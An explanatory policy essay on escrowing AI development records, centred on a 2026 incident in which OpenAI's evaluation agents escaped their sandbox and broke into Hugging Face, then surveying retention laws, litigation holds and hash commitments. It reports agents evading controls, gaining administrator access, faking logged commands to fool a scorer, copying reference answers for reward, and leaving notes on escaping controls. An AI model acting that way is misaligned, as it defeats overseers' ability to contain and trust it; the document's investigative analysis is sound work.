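# Escrowing AI development records for investigation after an incident

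## What would be escrowed, and why the question arose in 2026

In record escrow, a company places records, or the means to read them, with an outside custodian who releases them only under conditions agreed in advance. The release condition is the event or order that allows the records to be opened, and it also determines who may open them. An AI developer would escrow the records its staff and software produce while they train a model, test it and decide what to do with it. If the model later causes harm, investigators will want to know what the developer had built, what it had learned and why it went ahead. Escrow is one proposal for making sure they can. An incident in the summer of 2026 gave the proposal a concrete case.

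### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the models as agents, which issue commands and use tools over many steps, and had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that did most of what followed. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but on July 8 they reached it through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models and datasets.

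Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes an attack by autonomous agents that the company had detected itself, before OpenAI did, and analysed from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the agents. OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.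 By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and twelve since OpenAI's agents reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of the software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The report does not include the reasoning behind the June advice or what the people who restarted the tests knew.

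Three reconstructions of the attack followed, each from a different set of records. Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, and Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. While fighting off the intrusion, the company had recovered logs the agents left on an outside machine. It rebuilt the actions from those logs and matched them with its own platform logs. OpenAI used its test transcripts, the training runs behind the models, and the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) in millions of runs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the third account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with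 about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

The records available to investigators affected their findings. Hugging Face, which had the agents' actions, inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had the same transcripts and more, and still says the agents were looking for solutions. The transcripts have not settled the disagreement, but without them there would be little evidence to discuss.

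OpenAI controlled all the information from inside the lab. It invited the outside investigators, chose the dates they could examine, and had the right to remove non-public information from their text. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls in drafting.

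The law required very little of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reviewed the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it arguable that none of them required OpenAI to report the incident. Those laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep. In a letter of August 4, two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident, state attorneys general (2026) asked the company to preserve its records.

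### The four kinds of record

A data manifest lists the datasets used in a training run, with their versions, sources and filters. The engineers who assemble the training data produce it, mostly with software. It is much smaller than the data it describes. A list of ten million files, at 200 bytes an entry, takes up two gigabytes. An investigator would use it to find out what a model had learned from and whether questions from a safety test had leaked into its training. A list of texts is not enough for current models, because developers also train them by setting tasks and rewarding success. OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had broken into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and been rewarded for doing so. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and a route to the internet were open. A manifest would have to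 cover tasks and training environments to be of any use in explaining what happened in July.

Evaluation results are test scores, which fit on a few pages. Evaluation transcripts are the full logs of single test runs, with prompts, outputs, tool calls and settings. The test software writes them automatically for the lab's evaluation team or an outside firm. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At four characters a token, a transcript of five million tokens is about 20 megabytes, so 1,300 of that length would fit on a memory stick. Transcripts are harder to read than to store. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model time, mostly on AI agents that read for them, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. Transcripts can show what a model did, under what conditions, and whether it had done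 anything similar before. Robinson (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found three incidents of its own by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training. Training software saves checkpoints at intervals, and they are by far the largest of the four kinds of record. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The optimizer state, which engineers need to resume training from that point, commonly adds twelve bytes per parameter, bringing the total to fourteen terabytes. A long run can leave many such copies. With a checkpoint, an investigator can run the model again, put new questions to it and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also takes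 work to establish which checkpoints exist. OpenAI's responders reported that the whole model family had been shut down by July 23, then found another checkpoint of it on July 29.

Risk deliberations are the memos, minutes, messages and sign-offs in which staff weigh whether to train, use or release a model. Safety researchers, managers, lawyers, executives and board members all write them. They take up almost no storage space, but they are scattered across chat channels, shared documents and calendars, and some of the most important exchanges are spoken. They are the best evidence of why a lab acted as it did. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on a scope that excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so only OpenAI can still explain the advice of June 27.

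Some deliberation is more formal. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses what the company's frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to leadership. A developer can also set out its reasoning in a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe. A lab that does both should have an argument, a recommendation and a decision for each model, all obvious candidates for deposit. But a safety case is an argument for going ahead. A colleague's objection to it may exist only as a chat message, which a custodian who received only the safety case would never see.

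### Keeping, proving and placing

A developer has kept a record if the file still exists and someone can find it. A developer can lose records by deleting old logs to save space, or through an ordinary technical fault. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset.

Showing that nobody has altered a record since it was made requires a further step, usually computing a fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page memo or a fourteen-terabyte checkpoint. By publishing the string, a developer makes a commitment, which fixes the file's content as of that date without revealing any of it. Wijk and colleagues used a copy of the message board from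 July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator powers over the machines that ran it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the entries but could not rule it out. Nightly copies with published fingerprints would have let them check.

Fingerprinting a record does not make it accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own logged commands as small trials of a technique for fooling the test's scorer. If OpenAI had fingerprinted those files as soon as they were complete, it would have certified the fake commands along with the rest.

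Placing a record outside the developer's control is a separate step, after which the developer can no longer delete the record or decide who reads it. Hugging Face's platform logs were outside OpenAI's control by accident, because the agents had trespassed on someone else's computers. If the agents had done their damage inside OpenAI, there might have been no outside log. OpenAI's transcripts could be complete and unaltered and still be available only on OpenAI's terms. Record escrow is mainly meant to remove that control, though a deposit is much less useful if nobody can show that it is complete or unaltered.

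The software trade already uses "escrow" for a different arrangement, in which a vendor deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The deposit protects the customer's business, and the customer can test it by building and running the program. Record escrow benefits investigators, courts and the people harmed, and the depositor may be the party under investigation. There is no comparable way to test whether the records are complete, because an archive with a missing memo looks the same as one where nobody wrote the memo.

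### An invented case

The following case is invented. A lab has a rule that it will not release a model that scores above 50% on a test for a dangerous capability. A new model takes the test three times and scores 31%, 44% and 52%. The lab's release document gives only the average, 42%. A member of the safety staff writes a memo against release, but a senior manager overrides it. The lab releases the model, and harm follows four months later.

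Reporting the average might have been honest. If the lab ran the same test on the same model three times, the scores differ only by luck, and the average is the best estimate available. But on a test of 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between the first and last scores is about 7 points, and the actual difference is 21, so something probably changed between the runs. If the testers were getting better at drawing out what the model could do, 52% is the figure closest to the truth, and the average understates the model's ability. Even then, a single score of 52% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, so it does not prove that the model was over the limit. Someone who has only the average of 42% cannot work out any of this.

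Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to learn about the Hugging Face incident, including the prompts, the safeguards in place, any earlier warnings and the delay before detection. An investigator of the invented case would have similar questions:

- Did all three runs use the same checkpoint, and is it the one the lab released?
- What changed between the runs: the prompts, the tools, the time allowed, the scoring?
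- Did the lab run the test on other occasions and leave those scores out?
- Did it decide to report an average before it saw the 52%, or afterwards?
- Did the training data include the test's own questions, or material that taught the capability?
- What did the memo argue, who read it, and what reason did the manager give for overriding it?
- Did the people who approved the release see three scores or one?
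- What did the lab learn in the four months after release, and did it change the model or its safeguards?
- Did the capability contribute to the harm, or would the harm have happened without it?

There are four positions on how to ensure that an investigator can get answers. The first is to leave the records with the developer and rely on legal duties and penalties to obtain them after an incident. The second is to have the developer keep the records but publish fingerprints of them as it makes them. The third is a full deposit, which would place the records with a custodian before any incident. Supporters of the fourth think a sealed archive comes too late to prevent anything, and would give outsiders continuous access to the models, records and staff while decisions can still be changed.

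## The case for leaving records with the developer and compelling them after an incident

Under present rules, AI developers in the United States, like most other companies, hold their own records. A lab keeps what it finds useful and deletes the rest on its own schedule, but it must stop deleting once it can foresee a lawsuit or an investigation. Investigators then use subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents or testimony, and a court can punish a lab that has failed to preserve evidence.

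Most training runs and tests never hurt anyone, so nobody would ever open most of an archive built in advance. Under the present rule, which leaves records with the developer, a lab pays for searching, sorting and handing them over only when something has gone wrong. Nobody makes extra copies of a model's parameters, or of transcripts that show step by step how to break into a company, so thieves have fewer places to steal them from.

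Investigators who request records after an incident also know better what to ask for. Someone listing records for deposit in early 2026 would have been unlikely to include a message board that agents had improvised, yet the board became one of the main sources on the July intrusion. An investigator writing a subpoena in August could ask for it. A subpoena can also compel the people who wrote the records to explain, under oath, what a two-line chat message meant.

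Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not started. Supporters of the present rule can defend it without trusting labs to be honest, as long as they believe that a lab's managers and lawyers fear such penalties more than the contents of the records.

### What the law already makes developers keep

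LaRoche criticizes the state laws for not specifying what evidence to keep, and their texts largely support this. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents it must publish, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention clause does not cover memos, transcripts or checkpoints that never contributed to a published document.

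The incident reports will not supply the missing information. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

New York came close to a much stronger rule. The version lawmakers first passed, as the National Law Review summarises it, required developers to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. In the invented case of the three test scores, the rule would have covered every run the lab used in its assessment. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,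 the governor signed this version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article. For record-keeping, its replacement has only California's five-year rule on redacted information, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

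The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have made developers keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Illinois goes a little further. Besides its rule on redactions, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill that would require audits nationally. Under the Illinois act, the developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. An investigator would want that report because the auditor must list and explain any material deviations from the law and describe the information the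 audit team reviewed. But the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or keep the underlying material, so those records could easily be gone by the time an investigator reads the report. Illinois also defines deployment as making a model available to third parties for purposes other than research or evaluation, so a research model like the one in the July intrusion has no deployment period from which to calculate how long a report must be kept.

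On September 9, Newsom signed the two auditing bills that California's legislature had passed in August, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One, SB 813, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent assessments and takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The other, AB 1405, requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers after that. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 from the California Legislature required auditors to keep for at least ten years the documents that showed the basis of their results. Such a rule would leave some of the evidence with someone other than the developer.

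LaRoche's claim needs two small qualifications. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework to keep test transcripts for five years, deleting them sooner would break the law, but no developer has to make that promise. New York's regulators can also write rules, and may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. The statute describes that power in terms of reporting and publication, so it is doubtful that they could use it to order a lab to keep records before an incident.

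The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation, including where the training data came from and how they selected it. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives the details for the most capable models. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their models, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also track the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show these to the EU's AI Office on request.

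| Law or code | What the developer must keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Unredacted audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years |
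| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Descriptions of the model, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years after release |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Data gathered for serious incident reports | At least 5 years |

Of the rules discussed here, only the European ones cover the reasons for a decision, and even they mostly call for descriptions. A lab could describe its three test runs accurately, delete the transcripts and still have kept everything the Code lists. An investigator who doubted the description would have nothing to check it against.

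### How a litigation hold works

In the United States, the main requirement to keep records comes from a more general duty to preserve evidence, which applies to anyone who may end up in court. The duty begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation. A formal complaint, a subpoena or a letter threatening to sue is enough to trigger it. An event can also trigger it if any sensible lawyer would expect claims to follow, but a vague sense that the business is risky does not.

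The company's lawyers then work out what the dispute is likely to be about, which employees and systems have relevant records, and how far back to go. They tell those employees in writing not to delete anything relevant. Technical staff switch off automatic deletion for the accounts and systems concerned, stop wiping the laptops of people who leave, and ask outside suppliers to do the same. The lawyers are supposed to check that these steps were taken and widen the hold if the dispute grows. The company only has to keep what is relevant and proportionate to the case.

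If electronic records disappear anyway, a federal judge in a civil case turns to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in 2015. The judge has to work through several questions:

1. Did the party already have a duty to preserve the information when it lost it?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is the information gone for good, with no way to restore it or get it from somewhere else?
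4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order whatever is needed to cure the harm, and no more. The judge might make the party pay costs, or let the other side tell the jury about the loss.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

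The test of intent is hard to meet, and even gross carelessness does not satisfy it. The drafters chose this standard because companies had been keeping enormous amounts of data for fear that an honest mistake would bring a harsh penalty. An AI lab that runs a hold badly will probably lose money, but it could lose the case if it acts dishonestly. The rule does not penalize a deletion made before the duty to preserve began, because the judge must first find that the duty existed at the time.

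### What investigators demanded from OpenAI

OpenAI must have known that litigation was possible once it learned, on July 20, that its agents had broken into another company. In a letter dated August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information" and listed eleven categories. They warned that a failure to act could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The letter was a request rather than an order, and its main legal use is to prevent OpenAI from arguing later that it did not expect a case.

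The attorneys general asked for materials on what the agents did in the intrusion (category 1), how OpenAI found out (2), the unreleased model (3), and OpenAI's internal reviews and public statements (4). They also asked for records of other episodes, including cases in which models had used exposed credentials (5), past and current tests of advanced hacking, such as ExploitGym (6), and earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models (7). Category 8 covers notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls. The last three categories cover the policies meant to keep testing safe (9), any concerns or recommendations about safeguards (10), and the staff who were involved in any of this or knew about it (11).

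The letter's categories cover most of the four kinds of record. Transcripts fall under several categories, checkpoints of the research model fall under category 3, and the June 27 advice that nobody needed to stop the test run probably falls under category 2 or 10. The letter does not mention a data manifest, although "all materials" about the unreleased model would include one if it existed. A hold preserves only what a company already has, so if OpenAI never listed the tasks and environments it used to train that model, no preservation letter can make it produce the list as it would have looked in June.

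The attorneys general also depended on information that was already public. They took the wording about the agent's notes from a Reuters story and much of the rest from OpenAI's announcement. The broad categories would cover things they had not heard of, but OpenAI's lawyers decide what falls inside them.

Alabama followed up with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on August 24. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how much an investigator can demand. One of its 16 requests orders OpenAI to name every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and another orders it to hand over all documents about those concerns. OpenAI must produce every draft of a document as well as the final version, list anything it withholds as privileged, and immediately report any loss of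 relevant material. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why.

These instructions directly address the worry that a lab might quietly lose an awkward memo. They work less well if nobody remembers the memo, because someone at OpenAI can describe a missing document's author, recipients, date and contents only if they know it existed.

The subpoena also shows how poorly legal practice fits an AI lab's records. It borrows its definition of a document from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which count numbers set down in any form as a writing, so even a checkpoint is arguably a document. But unless the office agrees to another format, OpenAI must supply its documents as page images, 8.5 by 11 inches, with no more than 1,000 to a folder. At 3,000 characters a page, a 20-megabyte transcript would fill about 6,700 pages. The 1,300 transcripts that Wijk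 and colleagues examined would come to nearly nine million pages if they were all that long. The two sides would no doubt agree on a more sensible format, but they would be negotiating it after the harm, while the investigators waited.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with his own investigative subpoena. Duball reported on October 2, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that Bonta wanted more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, so a hold covering only records related to Hugging Face would have been too narrow.

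Duball also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of the three said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research in the review of the July incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI in August not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing, but public information doesn't establish whether these cases qualify. Either way, an investigator who relies on a subpoena needs insiders who know which records exist and are willing to identify them, and firings like these may make other employees more cautious.

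The federal government has tried to influence what records companies keep before anything goes wrong. On December 3, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge a company's controls over AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, and of what the system itself did. They are also to ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. The memo singles out zero data retention, in which an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs, as a choice a company should be able to justify.

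The memo creates no new legal duties for companies and prescribes no method of keeping records. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms, so a lab with poor logs might get a worse deal. Under the department's general policy for corporate cases, a company that wants lenient treatment has to remedy its misconduct, which includes retaining business records, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. These incentives all depend on the possibility of a criminal case. According to the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system is not in itself a crime, and weak controls do not normally prove criminal intent. Prosecutors may therefore never consider charges over an accident like the one in July.

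### How holds have performed

The best-known recent failure of a hold is Google's. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its app store for Android phones. Google put several hundred employees under a hold but let each of them decide whether to turn on chat history. With history off, its internal chat system erased one-to-one messages after 24 hours. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of the chats. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic.

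Supporters of the present rule think it worked in this case, because a judge applied nearly the harshest remedy available to a very large company that had lost evidence on purpose. But nobody recovered the missing chats, and the jury did not explain how much they counted. An adverse inference can help to decide a lawsuit between two companies, but it is of little use to an investigator who needs to know why a model behaved as it did, or what the staff understood on a particular day. The penalty is also hard to predict. In the government's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta considered the same habit of deleting chats and in August 2024 declined to impose sanctions, because they would not have changed the outcome.

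A hold can also save far too much. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT produces for its users. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. Business customers with special agreements on data retention were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. That autumn, Judge Wang released OpenAI from having to save new logs as of September 26, but the logs it had already saved remained available to the other side.

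The episode weakens the claim that the present rule burdens nobody until something happens and then burdens only the company at fault. It weakens that claim less for development records, because a transcript of an agent attacking a test server contains few private conversations, if any. The privacy problem would return if investigators needed the user chats that a lab had trained on, or if a released product had caused the harm. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that in June 2026 several states served OpenAI with a subpoena about the safety of its chatbot's users. The records in a case like that contain many people's private conversations. Because a hold covers only records related to the subject of a dispute, neither the Times's lawsuit nor an inquiry into chatbot users would obviously have obliged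 OpenAI to save the logs of its hacking tests.

Musk v. OpenAI better supports compelling records afterwards. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit into a business. The lawsuit brought out private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 about whether to make that change. It also brought out a 52-page memo, written for the independent members of the board, in which Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, set out complaints about the chief executive, Sam Altman. These documents record deliberation about risk, or something close to it, and it is hard to imagine anyone voluntarily placing a private journal in escrow.

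Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, so it nearly left no trace where investigators would look. A copy survived, but it took Musk, a very rich plaintiff with a personal grievance, to obtain it, about two years after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. People harmed by an AI system will seldom have as much money to spend on a lawsuit.

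### Deletion before the duty begins

A dispute over two collections of books shows the main weakness of the present rule most clearly. OpenAI trained earlier models on datasets called Books1 and Books2, stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them around the middle of 2022. Authors began suing the company over its training data in 2023, about a year after it had deleted the most direct evidence of what the models had learned from. OpenAI said it deleted the datasets because it was no longer using them. The authors suspected that the company had seen the lawsuits coming, and in November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. A rule requiring the lab to keep its training data would have prevented this dispute, which was still going on more than three years after the deletion.

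Even routine deletion can destroy evidence. Suppose a lab erases internal chats after 30 days. In the July case, a hold that started on July 20 would have saved messages from June 20 onwards. That includes the advice of June 27, but not what people said when they saw agents reaching the internet around May 26. A hold that started with the attorneys general's letter would have saved messages only from July 4 onwards, so it would have missed the June advice too. OpenAI described both episodes in its report, so some of its records evidently lasted long enough, but that was due to luck or good practice rather than a legal requirement.

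The gap is longer in the invented case, where the harm follows four months after release. Even a 90-day schedule would have erased the chats about the objector's memo before anyone expected a lawsuit, and the lab would have done nothing wrong under Rule 37(e). A lawyer for the victims might argue that the lab should have expected litigation because of the memo, but courts usually want something more specific than an employee's fear that a product is dangerous.

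Supporters of leaving records with the developer have a good reply, which is that the law could set fixed retention periods. If it required a lab to keep test transcripts, data manifests, selected checkpoints and release decisions for five years, the duty would begin when the lab made each record, regardless of when anyone first expected a lawsuit. New York's original wording imposed this kind of duty for tests. It required developers to record the information as well as retain it, which would also have addressed the problem of records never being created.

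The 2002 act that created the 20-year penalty also provides a precedent. Congress passed it after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud. Under the rules that followed, auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, including those that contradict their final conclusions. A similar rule for AI labs would preserve the memo arguing against a release along with the document approving the release.

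Storing the records would not cost much either. The 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would take up under three terabytes at 20 megabytes each, and a hundred full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up 1,400 terabytes at fourteen terabytes each. The cheapest archival cloud storage has cost about a dollar per terabyte per month in recent years, so storing all of this for five years would cost about $84,000. Wijk and colleagues spent several times that much on model time just to read the transcripts of one incident. Deciding which chats count as part of a release decision is harder, and a lab would want to know that before the rule applied to it.

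Fixed retention periods would make the present rule much stronger, and most criticism of the rule is about their absence. But the rule would still rely on the developer to preserve evidence that might be used against it, for years, without anyone checking. A lab that threw away a transcript in the first year might not have to admit it until an investigator asked for it in the fourth. If the lab did produce a transcript, the investigator would have no independent way to tell whether it was the file the test software had written or an edited version.

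## The case for publishing fingerprints of records without handing them over

If a lab publishes a transcript's fingerprint on the day its test software writes the file, an investigator who receives the transcript four years later can recompute the fingerprint in seconds. If it matches the published one, nobody has edited the file since. Developers could therefore keep their own records, as they do now, but could no longer change them undetected.

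A lab gives up very little by publishing fingerprints. It doesn't send anyone a transcript, memo or model, so there is no new copy to steal, and a competitor can do nothing with a string of 64 characters. Hashing also takes little computing time. A modern processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte a second, so even a fourteen-terabyte checkpoint takes about four hours, and a lab can divide the work among many cores. Publishing fingerprints also helps protect records from tampering by the models themselves, because an agent that alters a file cannot change a fingerprint already published elsewhere.

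Anthropic already publishes fingerprints of security flaws that its Claude models have found in other people's software (Anthropic, 2026). On November 2 its ledger contained 7,349 fingerprints, most of them for flaws that were still secret. Attackers could exploit the details before anyone fixed the flaws, so Anthropic publishes only a fingerprint at first and reveals the details later, when anyone can check that they match. If it withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. The same procedure would work for test results and memos.

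### Hiding a record that someone could guess

An ordinary fingerprint hides a long transcript well because nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, but a rival can guess what a short record says and check each guess against the fingerprint. If the lab in the invented case fingerprints a file that contains only the score "52%", a rival could hash all 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100 and find the match at once. A form on which a manager ticks "approve" or "refuse" would be even easier to guess.

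The standard solution is to mix in a random value. The lab picks a random number r, 32 bytes long, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where m is the record, H is the hash function and c is the commitment. To test a guess about m, the rival would now have to guess r as well, and there are 2^256 possibilities. When an investigator asks for the record, the lab hands over r and m, and the investigator checks that they produce c. The lab cannot substitute a different record, because it would need to find a second pair of inputs with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows how to do that for SHA-256.

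The lab has to look after r, a 32-byte value, as carefully as the record. Without r, the lab cannot show that a memo matches its commitment, so a lab with an embarrassing memo might lose r deliberately. A sensible rule would treat the loss of r as the loss of the record.

### One fingerprint for 141,006 test runs

Take the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face intrusion. A lab could publish a separate commitment for each run, but a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces them all to one string:

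1. The lab computes a commitment for each transcript, with a fresh random value each time. These are the leaves of the tree.
2. It puts the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives half as many fingerprints.
3. It pairs and hashes the results, and carries on until a single fingerprint is left. This is the root.
4. It publishes the root and the number of leaves.

With 141,006 leaves this takes 18 rounds, because 17 rounds cover only 131,072 leaves (2^17) and 18 cover up to 262,144 (2^18). To prove that a particular transcript was in the tree, the lab hands over the transcript, its random value and the neighbouring fingerprint at each of the 18 levels. The fingerprints are 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes in total. The investigator recomputes the path to the top and compares the result with the published root, without learning anything about the other 141,005 transcripts.

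The number of leaves can expose the loss of a document that nobody remembers. If a lab has published a count of 141,006 and hands over 141,000 transcripts, the investigator knows that six are missing, even if everyone who ran the tests has left the company. The lab could also publish a label with each leaf, such as "test transcript" or "release memo", so outsiders would know what kind of record was missing. Competitors would then learn how many tests the lab runs and when, which is the first real secret the scheme would reveal.

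### Proving the date

The dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records, and Anthropic warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. That hardly matters for software flaws, but an AI lab that dated its own fingerprints could write a cautious memo in September, after an accident, and claim to have fingerprinted it in May.

A trusted timestamp prevents this. The lab sends the root of its tree to a timestamp authority, a company that adds the time and signs the two together without seeing the records. The investigator then has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and the security of its signing key.

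A public log spreads that trust more widely, and the web already relies on such logs. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a company the browser trusts. In 2011 intruders broke into one such company, DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google that went unnoticed for more than a month. Google's engineers responded with certificate transparency, a system of public logs, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that do not appear in them. Each log is a hash tree that can only grow. Its operator regularly signs the current root and the number of entries. Anyone who saved an older root can ask for a short proof that the new tree contains the whole old one, so the operator cannot quietly remove or rewrite an entry.

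The operator could still cheat by showing one version of the log to the lab and another to everyone else. Outside witnesses make this much harder. Several independent organisations check that each new root extends the last one they saw, then sign it, and investigators accept only roots with enough signatures. Universities, regulators or even rival labs could do this for AI records, since they would handle only fingerprints. A lab would need help from several of them to backdate a memo.

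Outsiders could check less in a log of AI records than they can in a certificate log. Certificates are public, so Google can read the logs and notice a certificate it never requested. People watching a log of AI records would see only fingerprints, so they could confirm that nobody had removed an entry, but not that a test result was true or that a meeting described in a memo took place.

### Checking that the lab still has the file

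A lab could publish a fingerprint of its transcripts in January and delete the transcripts in February, and nobody would notice until an investigator asked for them. With a proof of retrievability, the lab has to show at regular intervals that it still holds the transcripts.

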